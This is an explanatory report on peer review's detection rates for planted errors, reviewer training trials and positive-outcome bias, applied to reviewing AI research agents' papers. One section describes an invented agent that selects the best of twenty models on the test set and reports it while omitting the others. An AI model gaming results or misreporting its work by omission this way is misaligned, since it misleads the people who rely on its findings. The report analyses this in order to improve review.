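# How Often Peer Review Catches Errors and Fraud, and What That Means for Reviewing Research Agents' Write-Ups

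## What a reviewer of a research report sees, and how detection is measured

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field and uses their written opinions to decide whether to publish it. Readers outside the field often take acceptance as a sign that somebody has checked the work. Since the 1990s, editors and researchers have tested how much reviewers check, mainly by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers report. In the best-known trials, most reviewers missed most of the errors. The same question now arises for papers that AI systems write about experiments they have run.

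### What reviewers receive and what they judge

A reviewer usually works from the manuscript alone, because the data, code and notebooks stay with the authors unless they choose to share them. The *Main Track Handbook* (2026) of NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, requires authors to submit one PDF with up to nine pages of main text, followed by references, optional appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. Authors may submit code and data in a separate archive, and NeurIPS encourages but does not require them to upload code. NeurIPS also collects figures on how much computing a project used but keeps them out of the review process. MIDL's *Full paper review guidelines*, for a 2026 conference on deep learning in medical imaging, do not require reviewers to look at the appendices or supplementary material they receive.

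Finding errors is only one part of a reviewer's job. Under the 2026 NeurIPS guidelines, reviewers judge quality, clarity, significance and originality, and only quality covers whether the work is sound. The conference does not expect them to verify every line of a proof in a theoretical paper. The job is even vaguer in medicine. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewed 22 randomised trials of ways to improve peer review and wrote that the primary functions of reviewers are "poorly defined", with some editors wanting an opinion on novelty and others on rigour or clinical relevance. A reviewer who misses a flaw may have spent the time on something else the editor wanted.

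Reviewers usually spend only a few hours on a paper. *A billion-dollar donation*, a 2021 estimate of what reviewing costs, draws on surveys in which reviewers put a typical review at 5, 6 or 8.5 hours. These figures may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how long they work. Newer figures are lower. Reviewers at three journals in 2022 and 2023 took a median of 3 hours, according to *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations*, and those in a recent pilot of a new review model, *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, estimated 3.5 hours on average. In a trial at the medical journal *BMJ*, Bruce and colleagues report, reviewers spent just under two hours on a test paper. A few hours are enough to read a paper closely and check some of its arithmetic, but rarely enough to repeat the experiments.

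### Research agents and their write-ups

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up experiments with little or no human help. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes the usual sequence. A user supplies a task, such as raising accuracy on a set of mathematics questions. The system then forms a hypothesis, writes and runs the code for the experiments, and drafts a paper. Some systems also review their own draft. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 are open-source examples of research agents.

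People submit the resulting write-ups (the papers or reports that present a study) to ordinary venues for review. Papers from research agents, with varying amounts of human involvement, have passed review at workshops of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 and at the main 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Luo and colleagues worry that this success gives unscrupulous researchers a reason to flood reviewers with agent-written papers under their own names. A paper may also go to an AI reviewer, which is a language model, with or without tools, that someone asks to review it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* that such reviewing reached production scale in 2026.

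Unlike most human studies, an agent's study leaves a run record, which contains the logs, code and intermediate outputs of everything the agent tried. A reviewer could in principle read this record, but Luo and colleagues write that journals and conferences judge mainly the final paper and only occasionally the code, and that the AI reviewers they surveyed read only the paper.

### Error, fabrication and gaming

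Reviewers might hope to catch several kinds of bad result, and the kinds leave different traces in a manuscript.

An honest error is an unintended mistake, such as an unsuitable statistical test, a flipped sign in an equation, or a percentage in the abstract that does not match the table. Readers can often spot such an error in the text because it conflicts with another statement or with what they know about the method.

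Fabrication means reporting data or results that nobody obtained. A careful fabricator makes the false numbers agree with each other, so a reader who has only the manuscript may find nothing to object to.

Gaming means obtaining a good score or result in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, with or without intent. It differs from fabrication because the experiment did take place and did produce the score. An agent can game a task without planning to deceive anyone if some step in its design passes on whichever attempt scored best.

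In an invented example, a user asks an agent for a program that sorts items into two classes and beats the best published method, which gets 71% right. The agent has a test set of 1,000 items. It trains twenty models with different settings and scores them all on the test set. It then writes a paper about the model with the highest score, 73%, without mentioning the other nineteen.

Suppose that each of the twenty models would get 70% right on an endless supply of new items, so that all of them are worse than the published method. On a sample of 1,000 items the luck of the draw scatters their scores with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. A single such model has about a 9% chance of scoring 72% or more. If the models' scores vary independently, the best of the twenty has about an 84% chance of doing so, and its expected score is 72.7%. The agent's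 73% is therefore close to what pure selection would produce. (Models tested on the same items tend to fail on the same ones, so the real inflation would be somewhat smaller.)

Post-hoc selection means running many analyses or models and reporting only those that did well on the test data. Luo and colleagues liken it to training on the test set, and they found that the selection step in both systems they examined favored strong test scores. The standard safeguard is to choose among models on a separate validation set and use the test set once, at the end.

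The agent's paper could consist of sentences like these:

| Statement in the paper | True? | Fact missing from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| The model was trained with the settings listed in the appendix. | Yes | The agent trained nineteen other models with other settings. |
| It classified 73% of the 1,000 test items correctly. | Yes | The other nineteen scored between 67% and 72%. |
| The best published method scores 71%. | Yes | None |
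| No test items were used in training. | Yes | The agent used the test scores to choose the model. |

Every statement in the table is true. The paper would contain a false statement only if the agent added one, for example by writing that it had chosen the settings on validation data, and it can avoid doing so by not mentioning how it chose them. The flaw is an omission, which means that something is left out of the report, such as failed runs or excluded data. A good reviewer may well ask how the agent chose the settings but won't find the answer in the manuscript, because the nineteen other scores are in the run record.

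### Detection rate, false-positive rate and base rate

We need three numbers to describe how well reviewers catch these problems. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, 10 of them contain a certain flaw, and one reviewer reads them all.

| | Reviewer reports the flaw | Reviewer does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with the flaw | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound papers | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

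The detection rate, also called recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate, is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer reports, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The base rate is the share of submitted write-ups that contain the flaw, here 10 of 100.

A detection rate means little by itself, since a reviewer who flags every paper reaches 100%. Nor do the first two numbers settle how far to trust a flag. In the table only 6 of the 15 flagged papers, or 40%, have the flaw. Writing b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

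b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

With the same reviewer, this share falls to 11% at a base rate of 2% and rises to 86% at a base rate of 50%.

The other column matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a paper. Of the 85 papers that the reviewer lets through, 4 have the flaw, so a clean review lowers the risk from 10% to about 5%. If the reviewer caught only 2 of the 10 flawed papers, 8 of the 89 papers let through would have the flaw, and a clean review would lower the risk only to 9%.

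The table allows one flaw per paper, but most experiments put several into each manuscript and count how many each reviewer finds. A reviewer who names three of nine serious errors has a detection rate of 33% and may still reasonably recommend rejection.

### Planting errors, and what the method leaves open

Nobody has a full list of the flaws in an ordinary submission, so the share a reviewer found can't be calculated. Researchers usually get around this by planting errors, so that a planted error the reviewer fails to mention counts as a miss rather than a difference of opinion. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Reviewers for the *BMJ* received the papers with the journal's standard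 guidance. Two researchers who did not know who had written each review counted the major errors it mentioned, and their counts agreed closely.

The list can itself be wrong. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in 74 papers from eight subject areas, then rechecked 40 of those errors and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous.

A larger doubt is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and concedes that he does not know whether they look like the errors authors really make, or how common each type is in real papers. AI models found nearly all of his first set, so he replaced it with subtler errors. A detection rate therefore depends heavily on which flaws the experimenter chose. Litvak made some of his by deletion, for instance by cutting the sentence that explained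 how a study's main measure was calculated. These deletions are the closest the method comes to the twenty-model case, but they still differ from it because a trained reader expects such an explanation and may notice that it is missing, whereas the agent's paper reads as complete.

Reviewers may also know they are being tested. Schroter and colleagues told their reviewers that the papers were part of a study, and they acknowledge that some may have made less effort because the task was artificial, while others may have tried harder because they were being watched. A few reviewers found the original articles through literature searches. Some of these assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised what had happened and looked harder for errors. In a trial of 527 ordinary submissions to the *BMJ*, published in *JAMA* in 1998, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans saw no apparent Hawthorne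 effect, meaning a change in behaviour caused by being studied. This is only partial evidence that knowing about the test matters little, because the trial measured the general quality of reviews and did not count how many planted errors reviewers found.

When reviewers don't know they are being tested, error counts can understate what they notice, because they may stop listing errors once they have enough to reject the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described in a 2015 letter to *Times Higher Education* how she once unknowingly reviewed a *BMJ* test paper. She listed three fatal flaws, offered to look more closely if the editors wished, and never heard back. Her score was presumably three, whatever else she had seen or would have found. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own trial.

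Many experiments also don't count false alarms. Litvak did not count them because the papers he started from had faults of their own that he had not assessed, so a comment that matched none of his planted errors might still have been right. The AI systems that caught more errors in his test also tended to make more comments, which could equally mean that they were sharper reviewers or less discriminating ones. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by giving each reviewing system an unaltered copy of every paper. They credit only one of the eleven earlier systems and benchmarks in their comparison with a full check of this kind. Even an unaltered copy may contain natural errors, so they used a mixture of AI judges and mechanical checks to decide whether each complaint was justified before counting it as a false alarm.

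## Errors planted in manuscripts at two medical journals

In the late 1990s two medical journals sent their own reviewers papers with deliberate errors and counted how many the reviewers reported. The *BMJ* did this to compare ways of running peer review, and *Annals of Emergency Medicine* did it to find out whether such a paper could serve as a test of reviewers. A few years later the *BMJ* ran a larger trial to find out whether training helps reviewers.

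### Eight weaknesses in an accepted paper

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues tested whether reviewers do better work when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. They inserted eight weaknesses of method, analysis and interpretation into a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed, then sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database.

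Of the reviewers, 221 (53%) returned a report. On average, they commented on two of the eight weaknesses (about 25%). Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

Neither signing reports nor hiding the authors' names from reviewers made a significant difference to how many weaknesses reviewers found. Reviewers who signed their reports and did not know the names found 1.7 weaknesses on average, while those who stayed anonymous and did not know the names found 2.1. The averages for reviewers who knew the names fell in between. Some of these reviewers did not know they were taking part in a study. The team pooled their results with those of reviewers who worked under the same conditions but knew about the study, and the combined average was 1.9. Pooling hides any difference between these two groups, but the team reported no significant differences in performance among the groups.

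Hiding the authors' names seemed to make reviewers more lenient. It roughly halved the odds that they would recommend rejection, though the result was borderline (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.3 to 1.0). When Bruce and colleagues later pooled the trials of hiding names, they found no effect on rejection rates or review quality.

### A fictitious migraine trial

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious manuscript to all 262 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 replied. The manuscript described a placebo-controlled trial in which intravenous propranolol appeared to relieve acute migraine. The team had planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it.

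These reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors. In addition, 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the paper's conclusions. This miss is more worrying than most because a reviewer could have caught it by comparing the conclusions with the results, without the raw data or any special knowledge of migraine.

Reviewers who found more errors gave harsher advice. The figures below cover the 199 who made a recommendation.

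| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |

Even the reviewers who wanted to reject the paper missed most of its errors. Reviewers missed minor errors more often than major ones in every row of the table, so they were at least concentrating on the flaws that mattered more.

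### Three papers and 609 reviewers

The training trial by Schroter and colleagues tells us the most, because the same people reviewed three different papers over most of a year. The team considered 1,256 *BMJ* reviewers, and 609 agreed to take part. (The later analysis of the errors counts 607.)

Each of the three test papers contained nine major and five minor errors. The team chose trials of general ways to organise clinical work, such as medical records and communication, which apply in every area of health care. Reviewers from any specialty could therefore judge the papers, so a lack of specialist knowledge probably doesn't explain the errors they missed. Reviewers had three weeks for each paper and were not paid.

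Everyone reviewed the first paper without training and found, on average, 2.58 of its nine major errors, or 29%. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0. These figures come from *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial.

These last two figures somewhat overstate how well untrained reviewers do. By then two thirds of the participants had been assigned to training, and those without it found only 2.13 errors in the second paper and 2.71 in the third. The reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had also been weaker, finding 2.11 errors in it, against 2.67 for those who carried on. Untrained *BMJ* reviewers thus caught roughly 24% to 30% of the errors, close to the rate Godlee and her colleagues had measured with a different paper.

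Individual reviewers varied a lot around these averages. *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on predatory publishers and peer review, quotes a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of spotting each of the nine errors, luck alone would give a standard deviation of √(9 × 0.29 × 0.71), or about 1.4. The observed spread is clearly larger, so some reviewers must have been more skilful than others or have put in more effort. The quality of a review therefore depends a good deal on who writes it.

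### Which errors reviewers noticed

Reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. A randomised trial uses chance to decide which patients receive the treatment, so that the groups start out alike. If a doctor can influence the choice, healthier patients may end up in one group, making the comparison unfair. This flaw can invalidate a whole trial, and it is one of the first that courses on reading medical research teach people to look for.

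Even so, many reviewers missed the biased randomisation, the most widely noticed flaw. Schroter and colleagues found that over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it. Fewer than 40% of the other reviewers, who were willing to see a paper published, did so for any of the papers, so most of them had overlooked the flaw or at least not mentioned it.

Reviewers were least likely to catch errors to do with the context of a study. The team singled these out when it warned editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors. The difference makes sense if reviewers mostly compare each step in the methods section with good practice. They can spot biased randomisation that way, but they may only notice a problem of context if they ask how the study fits with other research.

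The unsupported conclusion in the migraine paper does not quite fit this explanation. Every reviewer had both the results and the conclusion, yet about two thirds missed the mismatch between them. Evidently, a reviewer who has the evidence still has to make the right comparison to catch the error.

### From errors found to a recommendation

An editor can reject a paper without a complete list of its errors. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the most appropriate advice for papers as flawed as the ones they used, and most reviewers gave it. For the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who later dropped out, even though these reviewers had found less than a third of the major errors. In practice, an editor also combines the advice of several reviewers, who together will notice more errors than any one of them alone.

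This is the best defence of peer review to come out of the trials, but it has two weaknesses.

The trials contained no sound papers, so the rejection rates cannot tell us how well reviewers separate bad papers from good ones.

The papers were also unusually easy to reject because each contained so many serious errors. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each of nine errors, and the chances are independent, the probability of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.71⁹, or about 95%. The true figure is probably lower, since careless reviewers tend to miss everything. In Godlee's trial, the same calculation predicts that 10% of reviewers would find none of the eight weaknesses, but 16% found none. If a paper had only one such error, the same reviewer would miss it 71% of the time, so reviewers who reliably reject a paper with nine major errors may still pass most papers that have a single one.

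### Whether training helps

After the first paper, the *BMJ* team invited one group of reviewers to a full-day workshop, posted a self-study package to another, and gave the rest nothing. The workshop covered what *BMJ* editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial, and the package used the same materials. Participants liked both. About four in five workshop participants who gave an opinion expected their reviews to improve, as did a similar share of those who used the package and went on to review the second paper.

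The second paper arrived two to three months after the training.

| Result for the second paper | Self-study package | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, out of nine | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Quality of the review, from 1 to 5 | 2.85 | 2.72 | 2.56 |
| Share recommending rejection | 92% | 84% | 76% |

Trained reviewers found up to one more major error than untrained ones. That raised the detection rate from 24% to about 34%, a large relative improvement, but they still missed roughly two thirds of the errors. Review quality improved by less than the 0.4 points the team had decided in advance would matter to an editor. Training did not change how long reviewers spent on their reviews.

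The third paper, sent about six months after the second, tested whether the benefit of training lasted. The two trained groups reported 3.37 and 3.18 errors, against 2.71 for the untrained group. These differences were no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier performance and for the number of comparisons. The data fit a small lasting benefit as well as they fit none, so the usual summary that the effect disappeared is a bit too strong. The trained groups were still ahead by about half an error or more, and the gap narrowed partly because the untrained group did better on the third paper than on the second.

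Training did have a lasting effect on what reviewers recommended. On the third paper, 91% of the self-study group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Without a sound paper for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether training made reviewers more discerning or just more severe.

Dropout was also uneven, which led Bruce and colleagues to rate the trial at high risk of bias. The *BMJ* team suggested that people who had never opened their self-study package may have been less likely to return the second review, which would make the package look more effective than it was. They calculated that the gain in review quality would no longer be statistically significant if the missing reviewers would have scored about half a point lower than those who replied.

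The team concluded that it could not recommend the training it had studied. On the same day, the *BMJ* published *BMJ training for peer reviewers* (Schroter and Groves, 2004), which described reviewing as a largely amateur process that newcomers learn like apprentices, and announced free courses and a training pack. The two articles don't necessarily conflict, because courses can tell reviewers what editors want even if they do little to improve error detection.

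Later work has not found a much better form of training. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) studied new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* over four years. They randomly assigned reviewers to receive either the journal's written guidance alone or the guidance plus an experienced mentor. Reviewers were to discuss each of their first three reviews with the mentor. Editors rated the mentored group's later reviews no higher than the other group's. Bruce and colleagues combined the trials of training, mentoring and feedback from editors and found no improvement in review quality.

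Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, reached a slightly more favourable conclusion about errors. It reviewed ten studies, with 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts, and found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. This is compatible with the *BMJ*'s results. In most of the other trials, editors rated whole reviews, and catching an extra error or two may hardly change such a rating.

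Editors don't seem able to pick good reviewers by their qualifications either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Most credentials, including academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, did not predict good reviews. Earlier observational research had linked long training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing, so the question isn't closed.

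Adding a statistical reviewer seems to achieve more than giving every reviewer a day of general instruction. Bruce and colleagues pooled two trials at the journal *Medicina Clínica* in which some manuscripts went to an extra statistical reviewer. The final versions of those manuscripts scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on a quality scale than the others (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). The trials were small, with 43 and 62 manuscripts in the analysis, and the scale measures how fully and clearly a paper reports a study rather than how good the study was.

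### Gaps in real trial reports

These results may reflect the artificial papers used. Schroter and colleagues wrote that *BMJ* reviewers would not usually receive papers of such poor quality. The planted-error data are also more than twenty years old, and they describe single reviewers rather than reviewers and editors working together. Two studies of ordinary manuscripts partly address these limitations, but they also come from medicine, so they cannot show how reviewers in other fields would perform.

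*Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) examined 93 trial reports that the BMC series of medical journals published in 2012. These journals posted every submitted version of a paper online with the reviewers' comments, so the team could see what review had changed. A typical manuscript had two reviewers and went through two rounds of review. The team compared the first and last versions with CONSORT, a standard checklist of what a trial report should contain.

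The first column of figures below, derived from the team's counts, gives the number of reports that lacked an item at submission. The second shows how many of these gaps the authors had filled by the final version.

| Item | Missing at submission | Filled by the final version |
|---|---|---|
| How the random sequence was produced | 46 | 11 (24%) |
| Whether staff could foresee a patient's group | 59 | 9 (15%) |
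| Whether the study was blinded | 57 | 11 (19%) |
| Sample size calculation | 41 | 9 (22%) |
| Full results for the main outcome | 51 | 0 |
| Important harms | 62 | 2 (3%) |
| Trial registration | 43 | 22 (51%) |

For most items, review closed a quarter of the gaps or fewer. This is no better than the detection rates in the planted-error trials, even though these errors were natural and each paper usually had more than one reviewer. Registration is the exception, but reviewers were probably only partly responsible. They mentioned registration in 11 manuscripts, whereas authors added it to 22. Editors may have asked for the rest, but the journals did not usually publish editors' comments.

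The problem was mostly that reviewers did not ask. They commented on randomisation or blinding in 29 manuscripts, and in 27 of these the authors added or clarified something. They were also good at restraining overstatement. Reviewers questioned the conclusions of 30 manuscripts, and the authors of 27 toned them down. (In the other three the authors made the conclusions stronger than the results justified.)

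These numbers are not strictly detection rates. A reviewer may notice a gap and think it too small to mention, and a poorly described trial may have been well conducted. The sample also excludes every manuscript the journals rejected, including any rejected because a reviewer spotted a serious problem. Hopewell and colleagues add that reviewers may hold back when they know their comments will be made public.

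A second study, *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), also measured false alarms. Two experienced assessors checked each of 119 manuscripts on nine points. They judged 421 of the 1,071 items inadequate, either because information was missing or because the authors had changed the trial's main outcome. Together, the journals' ordinary reviewers flagged 19% of these inadequate items in the first round, and 20% of the 650 adequate ones.

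Reviewers were thus no more likely to comment on a point when the paper handled it badly than when it handled it well. Ordinary reviewers flagged 34% of the inadequate descriptions of how the random sequence was produced and about 24% of the adequate ones. For the definition of the outcomes, they flagged 28% of the inadequate descriptions and 43% of the adequate ones. Early-career researchers who worked through a checklist caught far more of the inadequate items in the same manuscripts. These results don't show that the ordinary reviews were worthless, because the journals had not asked these reviewers to go through the nine points and they may have had other good reasons to comment. But an editor could not have taken their silence on a point as a sign that the paper dealt with it properly.

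Reviewers can also make a paper worse. Hopewell and colleagues found that reviewers had asked for additional analyses in 20 of the 93 manuscripts. In 15 of these, the authors added analyses, for example of a subgroup of patients, that they had not planned before the trial and did not identify as unplanned in the paper. They presumably agreed to the requests so that their papers would be accepted. Some subgroups will show an effect by luck, just as the best of twenty models can look good by luck, and readers of these papers could not allow for this because they had no way to know that the analyses were unplanned.

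## The same flawed paper with a positive and a null result

The planted-error trials at the *BMJ* and *Annals of Emergency Medicine* measured how many errors reviewers catch on average, but not whether reviewers check a paper less carefully when they like its result. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* by sending reviewers at two orthopaedic journals the same flawed paper with either a positive or a null result.

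### One antibiotic trial, two outcomes

The team invented a randomised trial of antibiotics for people having a joint replacement or spine surgery. Every patient supposedly received a dose before the operation, and half also took antibiotics for the next 24 hours. Surgeons disagreed at the time about which approach was better, so either result would have been useful to them.

In one version of the paper, one of two approaches worked better, and in the other version there was no difference between them. The rest of the text was identical, according to Science News' *Journal bias*, a report on a 2009 conference talk about the experiment. Both versions contained the same five subtle errors in the same places, which only a careful, trained reader would find.

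In 2008 and 2009 the team randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one version or the other, and 210 returned a review. The reviewers knew they might receive a test manuscript during the year, but not which manuscript it was. In the table, the figures for each journal come from the conference talk, and the rest come from the published paper.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
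| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| – at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* | 98% | 71% |
| – at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* | 97% | 90% |
| Planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers of the positive version found 8% of the errors, and reviewers of the no-difference version found 17%. Both rates are well below the 24% to 30% that untrained *BMJ* reviewers found, probably because the antibiotic paper's errors were harder to spot. Most *BMJ* reviewers rejected test papers with nine major errors each, whereas almost everyone who read the positive antibiotic paper recommended publishing it.

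EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a digest for science editors, counts all three gaps as forms of the same bias, but one is easier to defend than the other two. A reviewer could defend recommending the positive version more often by arguing that surgeons learn more from it. That argument does not justify scoring its identical methods section higher or reporting fewer of the same errors in it.

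### What the gap in errors measures

Reviewers reported about half as many errors when the result was positive, a gap of 0.44 errors per reviewer. Both versions contained the same errors in the same places, so the gap can't be due to one version's errors being easier to find. Reviewers were randomly assigned, so a difference in their ability is an unlikely explanation. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials. Only the result differed between the versions, so the gap measures its effect.

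The two versions alone can't show which result changed the reviewers' behaviour. A positive result may have made them check less carefully, or a null result may have made them look harder for reasons the trial had failed. To tell which, the team would have needed a third group of reviewers who saw no result.

The counts also cover only what reviewers wrote down. A reviewer who has decided to recommend publication may leave out a small error, while one who wants to reject the paper has a reason to list every fault. The methods scores don't settle this, because a reviewer who had noticed more errors would give a lower score. The distinction makes little difference to the editor, since an error that a reviewer notices but doesn't report still stays in the paper.

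Some extra care with null results is reasonable, because a trial may find no difference if it had too few patients or measured the outcome too crudely. But trials with positive results have typical faults too, such as losing track of the patients who did badly, and many of these faults make a treatment look better than it is. Reviewers should therefore check the positive version just as closely.

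### Recommendations at the two journals

The positive version had an advantage of 27 percentage points at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, but only 7 points at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, which was not statistically significant. With about 50 reviewers in each group, chance alone would not often make the journals differ by this much, so the difference between their reviewers may be real. Raloff, who covered the talk for *Science News*, adds that reviewers at both journals scored the positive version's methods higher.

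Among real submissions to the first of these journals, however, Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) found similar acceptance rates for positive and other studies. Only the level of evidence, a grade for the strength of a study's design, was significantly associated with acceptance. *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, a study of controlled trials submitted for publication, also found no significant difference. Its adjusted odds ratio was 1.30 in favour of positive results, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with either no bias or a considerable one.

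These findings contradict the experiment less than they seem to. Editors make the final decision and may correct for their reviewers' preferences. Authors may also submit a null result only when the study is unusually strong, in which case equal acceptance rates would hide a penalty for null results. Neither study measured how many errors reviewers found, which is the experiment's most important outcome for this report.

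### An accidental error in 1977

An older experiment did include reviewers who saw no results. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a fictitious study to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, and 67 returned a review. The study tested whether rewarding young children for solving puzzles makes them less interested in puzzles once the rewards stop. The journal was behaviourist, and behaviourists, who used rewards widely in classrooms and clinics, mostly denied that this happened.

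All reviewers received the same introduction and methods. One group also saw results that supported the behaviourist view. A second group saw the opposite results, which Mahoney produced by swapping the data and labels of two curves on a graph. A third group received only the introduction and methods. The last two groups saw ambiguous data, with a discussion that interpreted the data in favour of behaviourism for one group and against it for the other.

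A "positive" result in Mahoney's experiment was therefore one that agreed with the reviewers' theory, whereas in the antibiotic experiment it was a difference between two treatments. Reviewers had a reason to welcome both kinds of result.

Mahoney had not planned to test whether reviewers caught errors, but he overlooked a typing mistake in the paper he sent them. The methods section said that eight children were divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Reviewers who saw results had a second clue, because the paper's table contained data for 12 children. The table below shows how many reviewers noticed the mistake, calculated from Mahoney's percentages.

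| Version | Reviewers | Score for methods, from 0 to 6 | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results support behaviourism | 12 | 4.2 | 3 (25%) |
| Results contradict behaviourism | 14 | 2.4 | 10 (71%) |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 5 (36%) |
| Ambiguous results, favourable discussion | 13 | 2.5 | 7 (54%) |
| Ambiguous results, unfavourable discussion | 14 | 2.7 | 4 (29%) |

The first two rows agree with the antibiotic experiment. One reviewer of the supportive version wrote, "I find little to criticize", while a reviewer of the contrary version complained of "so many problems with this paper" that it was hard to know where to begin. Among reviewers who saw clear results, scores for the methods were strongly correlated with recommendations about publication (0.94), although the methods were the same in every version.

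The third row shows the baseline, reviewers who saw no results. They noticed the mistake only slightly more often than reviewers who saw welcome results, which suggests that unwelcome results made reviewers more suspicious rather than that welcome results made them careless. But the baseline reviewers had only one of the two clues, so a neutral reader of the whole paper would probably have noticed the mistake more often than they did.

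These groups are too small to provide strong evidence. If one more reviewer of the supportive version had spotted the mistake, the difference between the first two rows would no longer have been statistically significant. In the last two rows, reviewers noticed the mistake more often when the discussion favoured their own view, which is the opposite of what simple bias would produce. Mahoney's experiment is best read as early support for the larger one, and as a useful reason for caution about the baseline.

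### A psychology study that found no effect

Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, found no evidence that people rate a study more highly when its result is significant. They asked 687 academics and 113 psychology students to read an abstract about test anxiety and rate the quality of the research from 1 to 7. The team varied the sample size (54 or 540 people), whether the main hypothesis test was significant, and whether the abstract contained a p-value that did not match its test statistic. Some of the academics read the abstract as part of a student's thesis and the others as part of a submitted article.

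Academics who rated it as an article gave it 3.55 on average when the main result was significant and 3.54 when it was not. The margin of error on this difference is about 0.28 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, so the study had a fair chance of detecting a moderate or large bias. Ratings were slightly higher when the sample was larger.

The mismatched p-value made no difference to the ratings either, and only three people pointed it out. Yet when asked how much various features matter, the same participants rated error-free statistics 6.07 out of 7 on average, and a significant main result only 3.29. They evidently valued correct statistics but didn't check them. So few people noticed the error that the study also can't show whether a welcome result makes errors harder to notice. Its results contradict the earlier experiments' findings about quality ratings but provide no evidence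 against their findings about error detection.

### Why the answers differ

The field alone is a poor explanation, because Mahoney's reviewers were psychologists too. Augusteijn and colleagues also describe a 1982 experiment in which reviewers of a psychology manuscript were three times less likely to reject it when its results were significant. The reviewers often believed they were objecting to the study's design, which was the same in every version.

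Psychologists may have changed since then, after years of public argument about publication bias and failed replications. *Metascience on Peer Review*, a field experiment by Elson, Huff and Utz, tested how significant results affected reviewers at a 2015 psychology conference. According to Discover, most earlier studies of this kind had found larger effects, and these reviewers may have been unusually aware of publication bias. The academics in the 2026 study may also have been unusually aware of it. They answered in early 2020, and the analysis included only 5.9% of those the team contacted, perhaps mainly people interested in research practices.

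The difference between rating a short description and reviewing a paper can't be the whole explanation either, because *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) used short descriptions and found a penalty. In the experiment, 480 academic economists read descriptions of studies in which the main effect was either large and significant or close to zero. The standard error, which measures the precision of an estimate, stayed the same. The economists rated the null results 37% of a standard deviation lower in quality and thought them 14 percentage points less likely to be published. Journal editors penalized them by a similar amount.

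The economists may have reacted more strongly because each of them judged four studies, some with large effects and some with none, whereas each participant in the psychology study saw only one abstract. Every version of the psychology abstract also included another significant finding, that anxiety rose more in women than in men, so even participants in the "non-significant" condition read about a study that had found something.

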